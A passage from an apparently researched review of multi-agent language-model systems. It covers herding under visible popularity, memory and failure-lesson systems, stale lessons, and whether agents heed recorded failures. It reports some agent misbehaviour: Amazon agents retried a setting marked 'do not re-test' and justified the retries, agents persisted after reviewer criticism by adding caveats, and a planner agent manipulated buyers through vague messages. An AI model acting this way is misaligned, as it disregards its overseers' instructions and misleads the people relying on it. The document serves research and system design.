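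The independent world shows what a population of one model prefers when its members cannot see each other. To measure how far visible counts pulled a population away from that, Hashemi and colleagues used a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(i) × log [p(i) ÷ q(i)]

Here p(i) is song i's share of all recommendations in a world with visible counts, q(i) is its share in the independent world, and the sum covers all 48 songs. D is zero if the shares are identical in both worlds. Averaged over the models, D was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models that don't reason before they answer diverged 2.4 times as far as those that do under weak influence, and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level when influence was strong, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged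 more than eight times as far.

Divergence alone could mean that every world moved towards the same few songs. In fact, parallel worlds of the same model ended up with different winners. Without visible counts, two halves of a population produced nearly identical rankings. Under strong influence, a song's share differed between worlds by 8.6 times as much on average. The order of events largely decided which songs won. The researchers correlated the songs' shares among the first 30 agents with their shares among all later agents, and also compared each world's overall shares with those in the independent world:

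| Population | Weak: match with independent choices | Weak: match between first 30 and later agents | Strong: match with independent choices | Strong: match between first 30 and later agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.998 |
| Five reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
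| Eight other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the ranking, and that ranking had little to do with what the same model preferred when its agents chose alone. People behaved like this only when the list was sorted by popularity, and largely ignored the early leaders when the counts appeared in random order.

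People also corrected themselves. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history into two halves and found that people's choices were closer to the independent ranking in the second half in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation with that ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Language models' choices moved closer to the ranking in some worlds and further away in others, and under strong influence the average change was near zero. Each world ended after 720 agents, so a longer run might still have brought a correction.

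Limited attention may be part of the explanation. An agent could recommend only the four songs it had chosen to read, so a song with a low count might never be considered. Agents could not tell from the count whether their predecessors had read a song and disliked it or had never opened it. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, but the differences between parallel worlds shrank only slightly, so limited attention does not fully explain the results. Popularity also came up in every reasoning log from one model, DeepSeek-R1.

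The comparison with people is rough because human participants listened to music, chose how many songs to try and downloaded the ones they liked, and in the weak-influence experiment they saw a grid instead of a list. People also tend to pick whatever is at the top of a list, even when the order is random, but most of the models did this very little. This habit probably explains some of the human herding under strong influence. If so, the gap between how strongly models and people responded to popularity itself is larger than the comparison suggests.

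A more important limitation here is that songs have no correct answer, so the experiment shows that visible counts replaced the models' independent preferences, but not that they caused errors. Agents that cannot see each other may also still have very similar tastes. Even in the worlds without counts, the models' recommendations were much more concentrated on a few songs than people's choices were. The Gini coefficient, where 0 means equal shares, averaged 0.45 for the models and 0.19 for people.

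More capable models were less susceptible to influence. Hashemi and colleagues ranked the 13 models by a composite score for coding, science and other tasks. This score's correlation with divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. Unpredictability also fell as scores rose. The highest-scoring model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer models, such as the GPT-6 Astra agents that Eichhorn and colleagues studied, may herd less on a task this simple. But the models that herded less did not reliably correct themselves either. Hashemi and colleagues also warn that harder tasks, social pressure or incentives to agree could make capable models more susceptible again.

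### When agents resist the crowd

*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to report the opposite. In its experiments, agents decide in turn whether to buy a new car that is either good or bad. Each agent sees earlier agents' decisions and receives a private message about the car, written by another model to a chosen level of reliability. The researchers gave agents various starting beliefs and measured how far a message moved them. Compared with Bayes' rule, agents reacted too little to messages that confirmed their belief and too strongly to messages that contradicted it. They therefore needed stronger public evidence than an ideal reasoner would before they ignored their own message and joined a cascade.

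If agents always behaved like this, groups would fall into fewer wrong cascades, as the table of decision rules suggests, but they would learn more slowly when the crowd is right. In one run with a bad car, ideal reasoners quickly became almost certain that it was bad, while the language models' belief that it was good fell more slowly because occasional positive messages kept raising it.

The two findings are compatible because the agents had different evidence to set against the crowd. Each of Arghal's agents had an explicit message in its context that could contradict earlier buyers. Hashemi's agents had to cut 48 songs down to four from the titles alone, with popularity as the most informative thing on the page, and read lyrics only afterwards. Arghal and colleagues also tested how an agent weighs its own message against a belief it is given, not how it forms a belief from a crowd's choices.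 The hundredth follower in a cascade adds no information, but an agent that treats every follower as fresh evidence could resist two predecessors and still give in to fifty. Arghal and colleagues also used a single model, EXAONE Deep 32B, whereas susceptibility varied enormously among Hashemi's 13 models.

If this explanation is right, developers who let agents see each other's choices should make sure each agent collects its own evidence first. Another result from Arghal and colleagues supports this. They added a "planner" that could change only how clear the private messages were and could not lie or omit facts. When the car was bad and the planner wanted to sell it anyway, it reduced the buyers' total welfare by 40% to 50%, partly by making messages so vague that buyers relied on the crowd.

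### Predicting a cascade from one agent

Baumann and Starnini (2026) found in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* that a crowd's influence on an agent also depends on the crowd's size. They asked a small open model, mistral:7b, whether it would share a political post that some of its contacts had shared. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction is the same in both cases, so an agent tested in a small group may respond quite differently in a large one.

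The researchers then tried to predict whole cascades from such tests. They queried the model 200 times for each combination of m and k and recorded f(m, k), the probability that it would share. In a network, an agent reconsiders each time another contact shares. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

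A chance of only 10% on each occasion rises to 41% over five occasions. This suggests a risk for failure records too, since an agent that sees the same warning every time it opens a repository has many chances to be put off.

Baumann and Starnini used these probabilities in an existing theory of how behaviour spreads through networks, and compared its predictions with simulations of 1,000 agents that queried the model for every decision. The predictions matched well, including the point at which a few initial sharers became enough to set off a cascade through most of the network. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts often failed. In networks with a few highly connected agents, they implied that a tiny number of initial sharers would set off a cascade, but in the simulations it took about 6% to 15% of all agents, depending on the post.

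This gives developers an alternative to a general ban on visibility. They could test a single agent with the kind of display it will actually see, such as a count of peers that have abandoned an approach, and estimate whether a group would cascade. But the testing takes about two million queries per post for agents with up to 155 contacts, and it has so far succeeded only for one small model with no memory, under a prompt that told it to maximise engagement. Deciding whether a library works is a different task from deciding whether to share a slogan about gun rights, and an agent that remembers earlier exchanges would need more elaborate tests.

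### The cost of repeating failures

The main drawback of independence is that agents repeat each other's failures. Based on the token use in Wang's experiment, 16 agents that work separately and all try the same dead end use about 272,000 tokens. If the first failure is recorded and the other 15 agents read the record and avoid the mistake, the total is about 40,000.

Agents built on the same model often don't provide independent evidence, as when all of Carlini's agents hit the same kernel bug. The extra 230,000 tokens may therefore not produce the 16 separate pieces of evidence that might justify using them. Keeping agents apart stops them from copying each other's errors, but doesn't remove errors that come from shared training. Developers can add variety by using different models, though the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured suggest that this helps only modestly.

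The argument for independence is strongest when the evidence is uncertain, the agents really differ, and many later agents will rely on the group's verdict. It is weak for facts that one agent can establish and another can check in seconds, such as the payments service's misleading success code. Pooling independent judgments adds little in such cases, and every agent that has to rediscover the fact wastes effort.

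## The case for showing a failure only where it applies

An accurate failure record can still mislead an agent that reads it at the wrong moment. Researchers at Stanford University give an example from a simulated online shop, where an agent had a list of lessons in its context, including rules for getting out of an unproductive search. The agent found a product that matched its instructions, but with those rules in its context, it kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

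The example supports a middle position between keeping a common record and keeping agents apart. A lesson from a failure usually holds under some condition, as in "if repeated searches return nothing relevant, broaden the query". A system can therefore store the lesson but show it to an agent only when the condition recurs. The lesson should include something to try as well as something to avoid. Many memory systems already select relevant lessons, but they do so only once, at the start of a task, before anyone knows whether the agent's searches will return anything relevant.

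### How Sentry delivers a lesson

*Sentry* describes a system from Stanford researchers that runs alongside an agent and stores lessons outside the agent's context. At each step, it examines the agent's proposed action and the last five rounds of reasoning, action and response. If the environment would not accept the action, Sentry asks the agent for a corrected one. If the action is valid, a language model checks for signs that the agent is stuck or that its reasoning doesn't match what it has seen. If there are none, the agent continues without seeing any lessons.

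When Sentry finds a problem of this kind, it labels the problem, for example as "repetition or looping" or "over-exploration". It then retrieves at most five lessons about the same type of failure, preferring those that share the most labels, and adds them to the agent's context with the evidence of the problem and some general advice. One lesson for the shop is to change one meaningful part of a query that keeps returning the same irrelevant results.

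Ten rounds later, a language model judges whether the agent has stopped the failing behaviour and resumed useful work. The model is not given the benchmark's reward or the task's outcome, so the method could in principle work where nobody scores the agent. Sentry stores a new lesson, which records the warning signs and the remedy, only if the agent has recovered.

The researchers compared Sentry with four other systems that step in during a task but don't keep lessons:

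| Benchmark | Agent alone | Best of the other systems | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, a simulated shop (average reward) | 0.170 | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| AppWorld, simulated apps (checks passed) | 25.6% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite, real software bugs (bugs fixed) | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Mind2Web Replay, recorded website tasks (share of steps completed) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.736 |

All these runs used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. With lesson storage switched off, Sentry scored only 0.295 on WebShop and 28.9% on AppWorld, so the lessons account for more than half of its improvement there over the agent alone.

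The most informative experiment on this question kept the lessons the same and changed only when the agent saw them. Sentry collected lessons on 50 tasks, and the researchers then froze the store and tested the agent on 50 others. With no stored lessons, the agent scored 0.251 on WebShop and 0.533 on Mind2Web Replay. With lessons that appeared only after a matching failure, it scored 0.364 and 0.651. In a third version, lessons still appeared after each matching failure, but the full list also stayed in context throughout. Scores fell to 0.296 and 0.599, so the permanent list cancelled about 60% of the lessons' benefit on WebShop and 44% on Mind2Web Replay.

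Even so, the agent with the permanent list did better than the agent with no stored lessons. This comparison covered only the 9-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one may be better at ignoring advice that doesn't apply. The lessons came from the same model's earlier tasks with the same tools. Lessons from a peer with a different model or set-up would probably be harder to match to the right moment.

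Another of the researchers' tests shows that Sentry's filter for new lessons can approve lessons from guidance the agent may not have needed. The researchers copied the agent at 200 points where Sentry was about to offer guidance, and let one copy continue with the guidance and one without. With guidance, 121 copies recovered, compared with 67 without it. In 55 cases both copies recovered, so nearly half of the successful interventions may have been unnecessary. Sentry's judge is given only the guided run, so it would approve a lesson from each of these cases. The filter is still worth having, since WebShop reward fell from 0.468 to 0.343 when Sentry stored lessons without it.

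### Lessons that fit the subject but not the task

Matching a lesson to the right situation is difficult even when the lesson's subject is clearly relevant. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the histories of 12 Python projects. A coding agent worked through a project's earlier tasks in order while a memory system took notes, then attempted a later task with the notes available.

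The researchers examined 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory, and found 115 failed runs in which a memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or the wrong stage of a process, sometimes after correctly identifying the files to change. In other runs, it adopted a solution whose assumptions did not fit the new task, extended an old fix further than necessary, or kept using a remembered approach despite evidence against it.

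In one task from the project histories, an agent was adding an option to xarray, a data-processing library, that controls whether an operation keeps metadata such as units. Its first version made some existing methods lose metadata whenever the user left the option unset, and a test failed. "Keep metadata by default" is a sound lesson for those methods, but an agent that applied it to a function that should drop metadata by default would create a bug.

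Chen and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant history does harm. They paired each run that had memory with each run on the same task that didn't, and counted the pairs in which only the run without memory succeeded. On 50 tasks that the agent could usually solve, such pairs made up 2.5% of the total, averaged across five memory systems, when the history contained only related work, and 3.7% when it also contained unrelated work. The share of pairs in which only the run with memory succeeded hardly changed (3.4% and 3.2%). These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each figure, although harder tasks showed the same pattern.

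The contrast was larger when the agent received full traces of earlier work instead of notes, with harmful pairs rising from 0.7% with related history to 4.2% with mixed history. Full traces also cut the agent's steps by about a third, apparently because it could reuse details that the notes left out, though they made its input much longer. A full trace may therefore be the best thing to show an agent, provided the right one is selected first. Selecting by subject is not enough, because mismatched assumptions were most frequent when all the history was related.

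In *EmbodiExp*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead write the conditions into each record. Their agents carry out household tasks in simulation. Each record lists a subgoal, advice, the conditions under which the advice applies, and the result that would show the subgoal is complete. When an action clearly fails, the system advises against it only under the conditions in which it failed. A missing confirmation of success does not count as a failure. Before using a record, an agent checks that the conditions hold and that the result isn't already in place. This check would have suited the agent in the online shop. Success rates rose from 50.0% to 68.0% on one benchmark and from 54.7% to 68.3% on another, though these gains also reflect advice drawn from successful actions.

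### Deciding who tries what next

If several agents learn that an approach has failed, they may all turn to the same alternative. A good record of what happened doesn't divide up the remaining work. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) documents this problem in CORAL, a system where agents choose their own experiments and share their attempts and notes. Four CORAL agents were rewriting libexpat, a library that reads XML files, in assembly language.

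Two of the agents started from equivalent versions of the code and decided to add the same check for duplicate attributes. The second agent submitted a nearly identical version two minutes after the first. It had read the log only at the start of its session, before the first submission appeared. After both agents noticed the overlap, the second posted a note to reserve the next feature, but the first had already checked the notes and did not look again, so both built that feature too. Within 13 minutes they had implemented two features twice, and neither duplicate improved the best score.

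Zhang and colleagues address this by having one agent, the Advisor, assign experiments. The software around the agents stores every candidate solution and result. In each cycle it starts a new Advisor session with the best code so far and a summary of what the agents have tried. The Advisor gives each of three Workers a specific experiment, and each Worker makes three attempts at it. A Worker sees its assignment, its own best version and feedback on its last attempt, but not the other Workers' records. It learns of a peer's failure only if the Advisor takes that failure into account in the assignment.

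The summary separates attempts that ran correctly without improving the score from attempts that crashed or gave wrong output. The Advisor is told to treat a crash as inconclusive, and a valid result without improvement as evidence against the approach. Several independent results like this are stronger evidence, but still do not prove that every version of the idea will fail. This is close to updating by Bayes' rule.

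On a task to make a small program run in as few processor cycles as possible, the system averaged 1,112 cycles over three runs, while the best of three rival systems averaged 1,276. It matched that rival's final result with 93% fewer tokens. It also finished first on four large programming tasks, although it trailed the best rival on all four after a quarter of the budget. Most of the other comparisons used one run per system, because a single run can cost thousands of dollars.

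To see what the assignments contributed, the researchers restarted the system from saved points and withheld the Advisor's proposals from the Workers. Over the next 100 million tokens, progress was 10% to 46% lower on the processor task and 53% to 84% lower on libexpat, averaged over three runs from each point. In all three of the later libexpat runs, all three Workers at some stage chose to add the same text-decoding feature. Agents also did worse with more to read, as they had with Sentry's permanent list. When Workers kept their assignments but could read the whole record and each other's code, they made less progress, and one full-length run on the processor task ended at 1,336 cycles, 224 worse than the average with restricted records.

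Agents can also divide work without assignments from a central agent. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, along with a forum where they could coordinate and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked independently, each on a section of code chosen in advance. With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent ones found 21 using 6.5 million.

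The coordinated agents used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, against 310,000 for the independent agents, but the two groups did not search the same code. The independent agents were told to stay in the core directories, and roughly half of the 266 flaws lay outside them. Within the core directories, the two methods needed similar numbers of tokens per flaw. Coordination therefore helped mainly by letting agents go where flaws were easier to find and specialise in particular kinds of search. It did not clearly make them better at searching the same place.

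Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the methods complement each other. But those 12 are more than half of the flaws the independent agents found, so their work would have added only nine to the larger group's total. The independent agents had a much smaller budget, and a larger independent search might have added more. Anthropic does not report what the agents learned from each other's unsuccessful searches, so the experiment is better evidence about dividing work than about sharing failures.

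### When a recorded failure stops being true

Whether a failure still applies depends partly on the software and the model involved, and both change. *REBASE* (2026) measured how software updates affect agents that operate apps through their screens. After an update, agents with experience from the old version succeeded 10.1 percentage points less often than agents with no experience. Experience from the new version raised success by 45.6 points. In 62.2% of runs, agents could still carry out the steps that the update had broken, for example because a button with the same label now led to a different screen. This delayed detection of the problem by three steps.

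A new model can also make an old failure irrelevant. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes six weeks in which one developer recorded 118 failures by coding agents and later replayed five of them on a current model. Three did not recur, with or without the developer's fix. Another, in which documentation no longer matched the code, recurred in every run that lacked an automatic check. Five cases from one person's set-up can't show how quickly lessons expire, but they suggest that lessons about a model's weaknesses may expire sooner than lessons about how a project works. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, engineers describe adding context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit. They now cite this as an example of an assumption that needs questioning as models improve.

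An outdated warning is harder to correct than an outdated recommendation. The next agent to follow the recommendation will see it fail, but agents that follow the warning never test it. Sentry's design partly avoids this problem, because agents don't see a lesson if the failure that triggers it no longer occurs.

A search for relevant records can return an outdated one that matches the task perfectly. *PACMI* (2026) therefore proposes that a memory system track which records depend on which others. If the payments service from the cq example began returning proper error codes, the system could mark the original warning and any workaround based on it as outdated, while keeping them as history. Agents do not reliably make such connections themselves. In *STALE* (2026), Chao, Bai and colleagues built 400 scenarios in which new information made a remembered fact about a user obsolete. Models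 often accepted outdated assumptions in a question and struggled to recognise that one change also undermined related memories.

A designer can handle expiry more easily by storing the software and model versions with each failure and rerunning the failed attempt when either changes. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) likewise recommends testing a new model on the old store. Versions are a better guide than a fixed period, such as the 90 days in Wilson's example, because a recorded failure may stop being true on the day of an update or stay true for years. But reruns take tokens, and a large store could contain thousands of failures, so it makes sense to start with the ones that agents consult most.

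### Misfiring detectors and mistaken advisers

Showing a lesson only where it applies requires some way to tell when it applies. Two members of the Stanford team reviewed 200 excerpts from Sentry's runs and agreed with its decision to intervene or stay silent in 86.0% of them. They also agreed with its judgement of whether the agent had recovered in 81.8% of the cases they checked. Unnecessary advice can be worse than none. When the researchers removed the check for whether the agent needed help and had Sentry offer guidance at regular intervals, WebShop reward fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 that the agent earned alone. Even with the check in place, guidance lowered the final score in 25 of the 200 paired runs and raised it in 74. The same model acted as agent, detector and judge, so all three may miss the same errors.

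A more basic limitation is that Sentry offers a lesson only after a failure. That is acceptable for a fruitless search, but too late for an agent that has deleted a customer's data. The failure also has to be visible, and an agent that trusts the payments service's misleading success code shows no sign of being stuck. For silent or irreversible failures, an agent needs the warning before it acts, which is what cq is meant to provide.

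A central adviser creates a different risk, because one mistaken judgement can steer every Worker away from a good approach. The Advisor works from a summary, and the Workers can't check its judgements against the full record. Zhang and colleagues consider the quality of its decisions an open question. With 15 Workers instead of three, the system didn't achieve the best final score on any of the four large programming tasks, though each Worker also had fewer attempts. All the tasks in the study had an automatic score, which gives an adviser much better evidence than it would have on vaguer work. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a game, which had no such score, telling them to take assignments from a designated CEO agent made little difference.

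Restricting what agents can read may also hide something useful. In another CORAL run, agents were building a compiler for the programming language Lua. One agent added number-formatting features and wrote a note about them, but a version of the code without them later took the lead. More than two hours after the note appeared, a second agent searched old notes for lost improvements, rebuilt the features and set a new best score. No failure had occurred that would have triggered a lesson, so a system like Sentry would not have shown the agent that note. Two other agents then restored the same features, with no further gain.

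## Whether agents heed the failures they can see

A failure record saves work only if agents act on it, even when it is shown at the right moment. The argument for independence also assumes that agents respond to what they see, since otherwise hiding it would achieve little. Most of the evidence concerns agents that repeat their own recorded failures. It may not apply to peers' failures, because an agent's own history is usually already in its context, but it may have to look for a peer's failure and then decide whether to trust it.

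### An agent's own failures

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents at Amazon ran more than 220 experiments to improve book recommendations. In one of two systems, an agent adjusted a model that sorts books into groups. Training this model for 100 epochs, or full passes through the data, made it overfit, learning the quirks of its training examples instead of general patterns. The agent's instruction file recorded this result with the note "do not re-test", but the agent still tried 100 epochs at least six times over several runs, and it failed every time.

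The agents tended to justify such retries by arguing that the context had changed. The argument has some merit, because overfitting does depend on a model's design, which the agent was altering. But if any change counts, an agent can always find a reason to ignore the record. Chandran and colleagues also blame the limited context window and the lack of lasting memory between runs, though neither explains the 100-epoch case well, because the instruction file already contained the result. In the other system, where one experiment took 9 to 19 hours, agents spent about five experiments, or roughly 45 to 95 hours, on settings already recorded as failures. The researchers don't report how often agents obeyed the record, so we can't tell from these cases how common such lapses are.

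In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had agents play puzzle games using screenshots and mouse actions. In one game, Bolt Unscrew, the player releases boards by moving screws into a few free holes. Moving a screw without releasing a board uses up a hole, and once all the holes are full, the level is lost, though the game doesn't indicate this. For a controlled experiment, the researchers took 24 failed attempts, restarted the level each time, and gave GPT-5.6 Sol either no memory of the attempt, its full history, or a summary the model wrote itself.

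None of these 72 retries solved the level, and neither did any of the 54 in a repeat with three models. Memory did affect how the agent played, since its first move differed between the memory conditions in 20 of the 24 cases. But 79% of retries ended in exactly the same dead end as the original attempt, and agents with the full history ended there at least as often as agents without it. All 24 summaries attributed the failure to execution, such as a click that hadn't registered, or to missing observations. None mentioned that the holes had run out, and 15 included instructions to resume the failed attempt.

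None of these failure records was good, so the result doesn't show that agents ignore good ones. The level may also have been too hard for any note to help, since agents with no memory failed every time too. In a separate test, the agent started on 24 boards that were already lost. Without help, it recovered from 8 by undoing moves or restarting. When it was told in one accurate sentence that the board needed recovery, it recovered from 23. So the agent did heed a correct statement, but recovering is easier than playing better afterwards. Of 45 runs that recovered after such a hint, 34 went on to create another dead end.

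On a later level, GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model that could also write code in this test, repeated the same mistake in each of its first five attempts, reaching a dead end without removing any boards. It solved the level on its eighth attempt. A human player made the same mistake once, changed the opening, and solved the level on the third attempt.

Agents can also persist with a weak approach after explicit criticism. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days on each of two research questions. Automated reviewers identified many of the problems that human experts later raised. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same direction. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly in a repeat of one project.

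*DeepEdu-F* (2026) also measures how often failures recur, in an agent that receives new lessons after it fails. The agent failed 142 of 500 tasks, and 81% of those failures resembled at least one later failure, judged by how similar their descriptions were. There was no comparison run without lessons, so there's no way to tell how many failures the lessons prevented.

Agents do better when they have already recovered from a similar error. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error went on to recover from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of a different type. Some of this gap may exist because certain types of error are always easy to fix. The result still fits the earlier finding that a failure is more useful when the record includes something that worked.

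### Evidence about peers

Anthropic's observations of identical agents are suggestive but hard to interpret. The 18 out of 30 agents that chose the same branch name all started at the same moment, with no earlier attempts to learn from, so their choice shows how similarly they behave but not how they respond to failure. The agents that hit similar failures despite being able to talk are more relevant. Anthropic had asked each of them to create something impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Anthropic doesn't report how many failures recurred or whether anyone posted about them, so it's unclear whether the agents had read about the failures they repeated.

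*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) gives clearer evidence that agents can be slow to respond to a peer's results. For each of 50 rounds of work, an agent chose between two peers, one better than the other. A standard bandit algorithm learned to prefer the better peer. Language model agents usually committed to one peer within a few rounds. In many runs they picked the worse one and kept choosing it even after seeing dozens of its results.

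*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It describes a Harvard University system in which teams of agents kept registries of dead ends that every other team could read. On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the system ranked above 74.4% of public leaderboard entries on average, compared with 66.1% for a single-agent system with the same computing budget. The logs include cases where agents abandoned exhausted directions or avoided redundant proposals, but the researchers selected these cases as illustrations. The teams also had a forum where agents criticised each other's plans before running them, so the registries may explain only part of the system's advantage.

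### A message board that agents could ignore

The voluntary-communication experiment by Eichhorn and colleagues is the most detailed study of what agents do when they can learn from peers but nobody tells them to. It covered 13 models from five companies, with five copies of one model in each run. The agents worked on hidden functions that took six numbers as input, only three of which affected the output. An agent could test each function on eight inputs of its choice and then had to submit a program that predicted the output for 4,096 new inputs.

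In the main comparison, all five agents had the same eight functions, though they didn't know it. If they chose different inputs and pooled the results, they would have 40 observations of each function instead of 8. Each function's score was 1 ÷ (1 + the mean squared error), so a perfect program scored 1 and one that always answered zero scored about 0.5. Each model ran ten times with a message board and ten times without.

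| Model | Average score without board | Messages per run | Change in score with board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | +0.02 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | +0.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.615 | 4.6 | −0.01 |
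| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.502 | 1.1 | +0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.504 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.443 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.527 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0 | 0.00 |

Nine of the 13 models posted messages, but only three gained much. Argon's score rose from 0.629 to 0.943, the highest of any model. If its error had been equal on every function, its mean squared error would have fallen from about 0.59 to 0.06. Argon posted fewer messages than Astra but organised the work earlier. In one run, an Argon agent asked its peers to hold their queries until it had worked out which inputs mattered, and they then divided up the remaining tests. Astra agents on the same functions did not exchange results until they had only one query per function left.

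Fable agents mostly posted summaries after finishing, when peers had little reason to look. At eight queries per function, only 4% of Fable agents read a peer's message, and at 16 or 32 none did when all functions were shared. Sol agents read more, but a fifth read nothing from their peers even at 16 queries, where reading was most common. A failure record posted under these conditions might go unread.

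The agents mainly shared data, formulas for fitting it, requests and plans. It's unclear how often they shared failed attempts. Eichhorn and colleagues sorted the messages by function, such as asserting, requesting or agreeing, and had no category for reporting a failure. None of the ten examples they give for these categories describes a method that didn't work. They also recorded whether agents retrieved messages, but not whether the agents used them. The large gains therefore show that some agents can learn from peers' observations, which is a different skill from learning that a peer's approach doesn't work. The observations had no noise and the agents had no reason to lie, so they hardly needed to judge what they read.

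In a variation, the researchers removed the board and left a request to share data in an unannounced shared folder. With the two smaller budgets, four and eight queries, at least one agent in every Sol or Astra group communicated. No Luna agent replied, although 149 of the 150 saw the request. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate.

### Why agents may repeat a failure they could have avoided

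The simplest explanation is that agents don't look again. In the CORAL run that Zhang and colleagues describe, two agents duplicated work because one had read the log only at the start of its session. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of checking again in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave four agents a store for intermediate results without telling them it was shared. Two of the agents each held half of a calculation and needed the other's result. At least one GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry in 50 of 50 runs with the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only 1 of 50 without it. A second, independently built version of the experiment gave the same two figures.

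Across nine models, at least one agent read another's entry in 493 of the 501 runs where such an entry became visible. Agents did not always believe what they read. In one run, an agent found a peer's answer of 77 under the name it had used for its own answer, judged it incorrect, and submitted its own correct answer of 52. Since agents already tend to read the log, a reminder to check it again just before starting a resource-intensive experiment may help them heed failures more than a longer log would.

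A second cause is that records show what an agent tried but not why it failed. The Bolt Unscrew summaries are an extreme case, and agents in the failure-only study by Zhao and colleagues also misread many of their failures. A peer could in principle do better, since it isn't committed to the original plan. But if it sees only the Bolt Unscrew summaries, it cannot discover that the holes ran out.

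The third possibility is that errors in an agent's context make further errors more likely. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. In ordinary runs, the small model Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions, and 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of it. Hard tasks cause more errors, which presumably explains much of that gap. The researchers therefore paused agents partway through a task and added failed actions to the history without changing the simulated household or the number of steps remaining. For comparison, they added neutral text of the same length.

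| Exchanges added | Change in success with failures | Change in success with neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.3 to −4.7 points | −0.9 to −2.3 points |
| 2 | −5.7 to −6.0 points | −3.0 to −3.8 points |
| 3 | −8.2 to −8.8 points | −5.6 to −5.9 points |

The ranges cover two pausing points, a quarter and half of the way through. Failures lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did, a real but modest effect. With three exchanges, about two-thirds of the loss came from the extra length. The added failures were invalid commands, from which an agent can learn much less than it would from a failed strategy.

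One way this could happen is by copying. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, compared how likely a model was to write a failing command before and after its history recorded the failure:

G = log P(command before the record) − log P(command after the record)

Seeing the record of a failed command made all six models tested more likely to repeat it. When a model chose among four possible commands, the record raised the probability of choosing the failed one from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the command's mere presence in the text accounted for 83% of the effect. Telling the models not to repeat failed commands didn't help, but replacing the command with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

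These models were tiny by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models in the same family copied less. Gumaan warns against extending the trend to large models. Copying therefore poorly explains the retries by the Amazon agents, which gave reasons for them. But Gumaan wrote the failing commands instead of collecting each model's own mistakes, so a small model would probably also tend to copy a peer's failed command if it appeared in full in a record.

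Removing failures from an agent's history can help or hurt. Wang, An and colleagues found that deleting one failed exchange raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points. In Gumaan's tests, however, deleting the failure and starting again led to the most repetition, because the model was back in the situation that had produced the mistake. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 319 unfinished planning tasks in which a different model had saved a wrong value. The new model got 51% of the remaining entries right with an uninformative note, and 66% with a truthful note of the same length that named the mistake and gave the right value. When the researchers instead rewrote the history so that the first model seemed to have saved the right value, but left the wrong value in place, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The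 rewritten history gave the new model less reason to fix the error.

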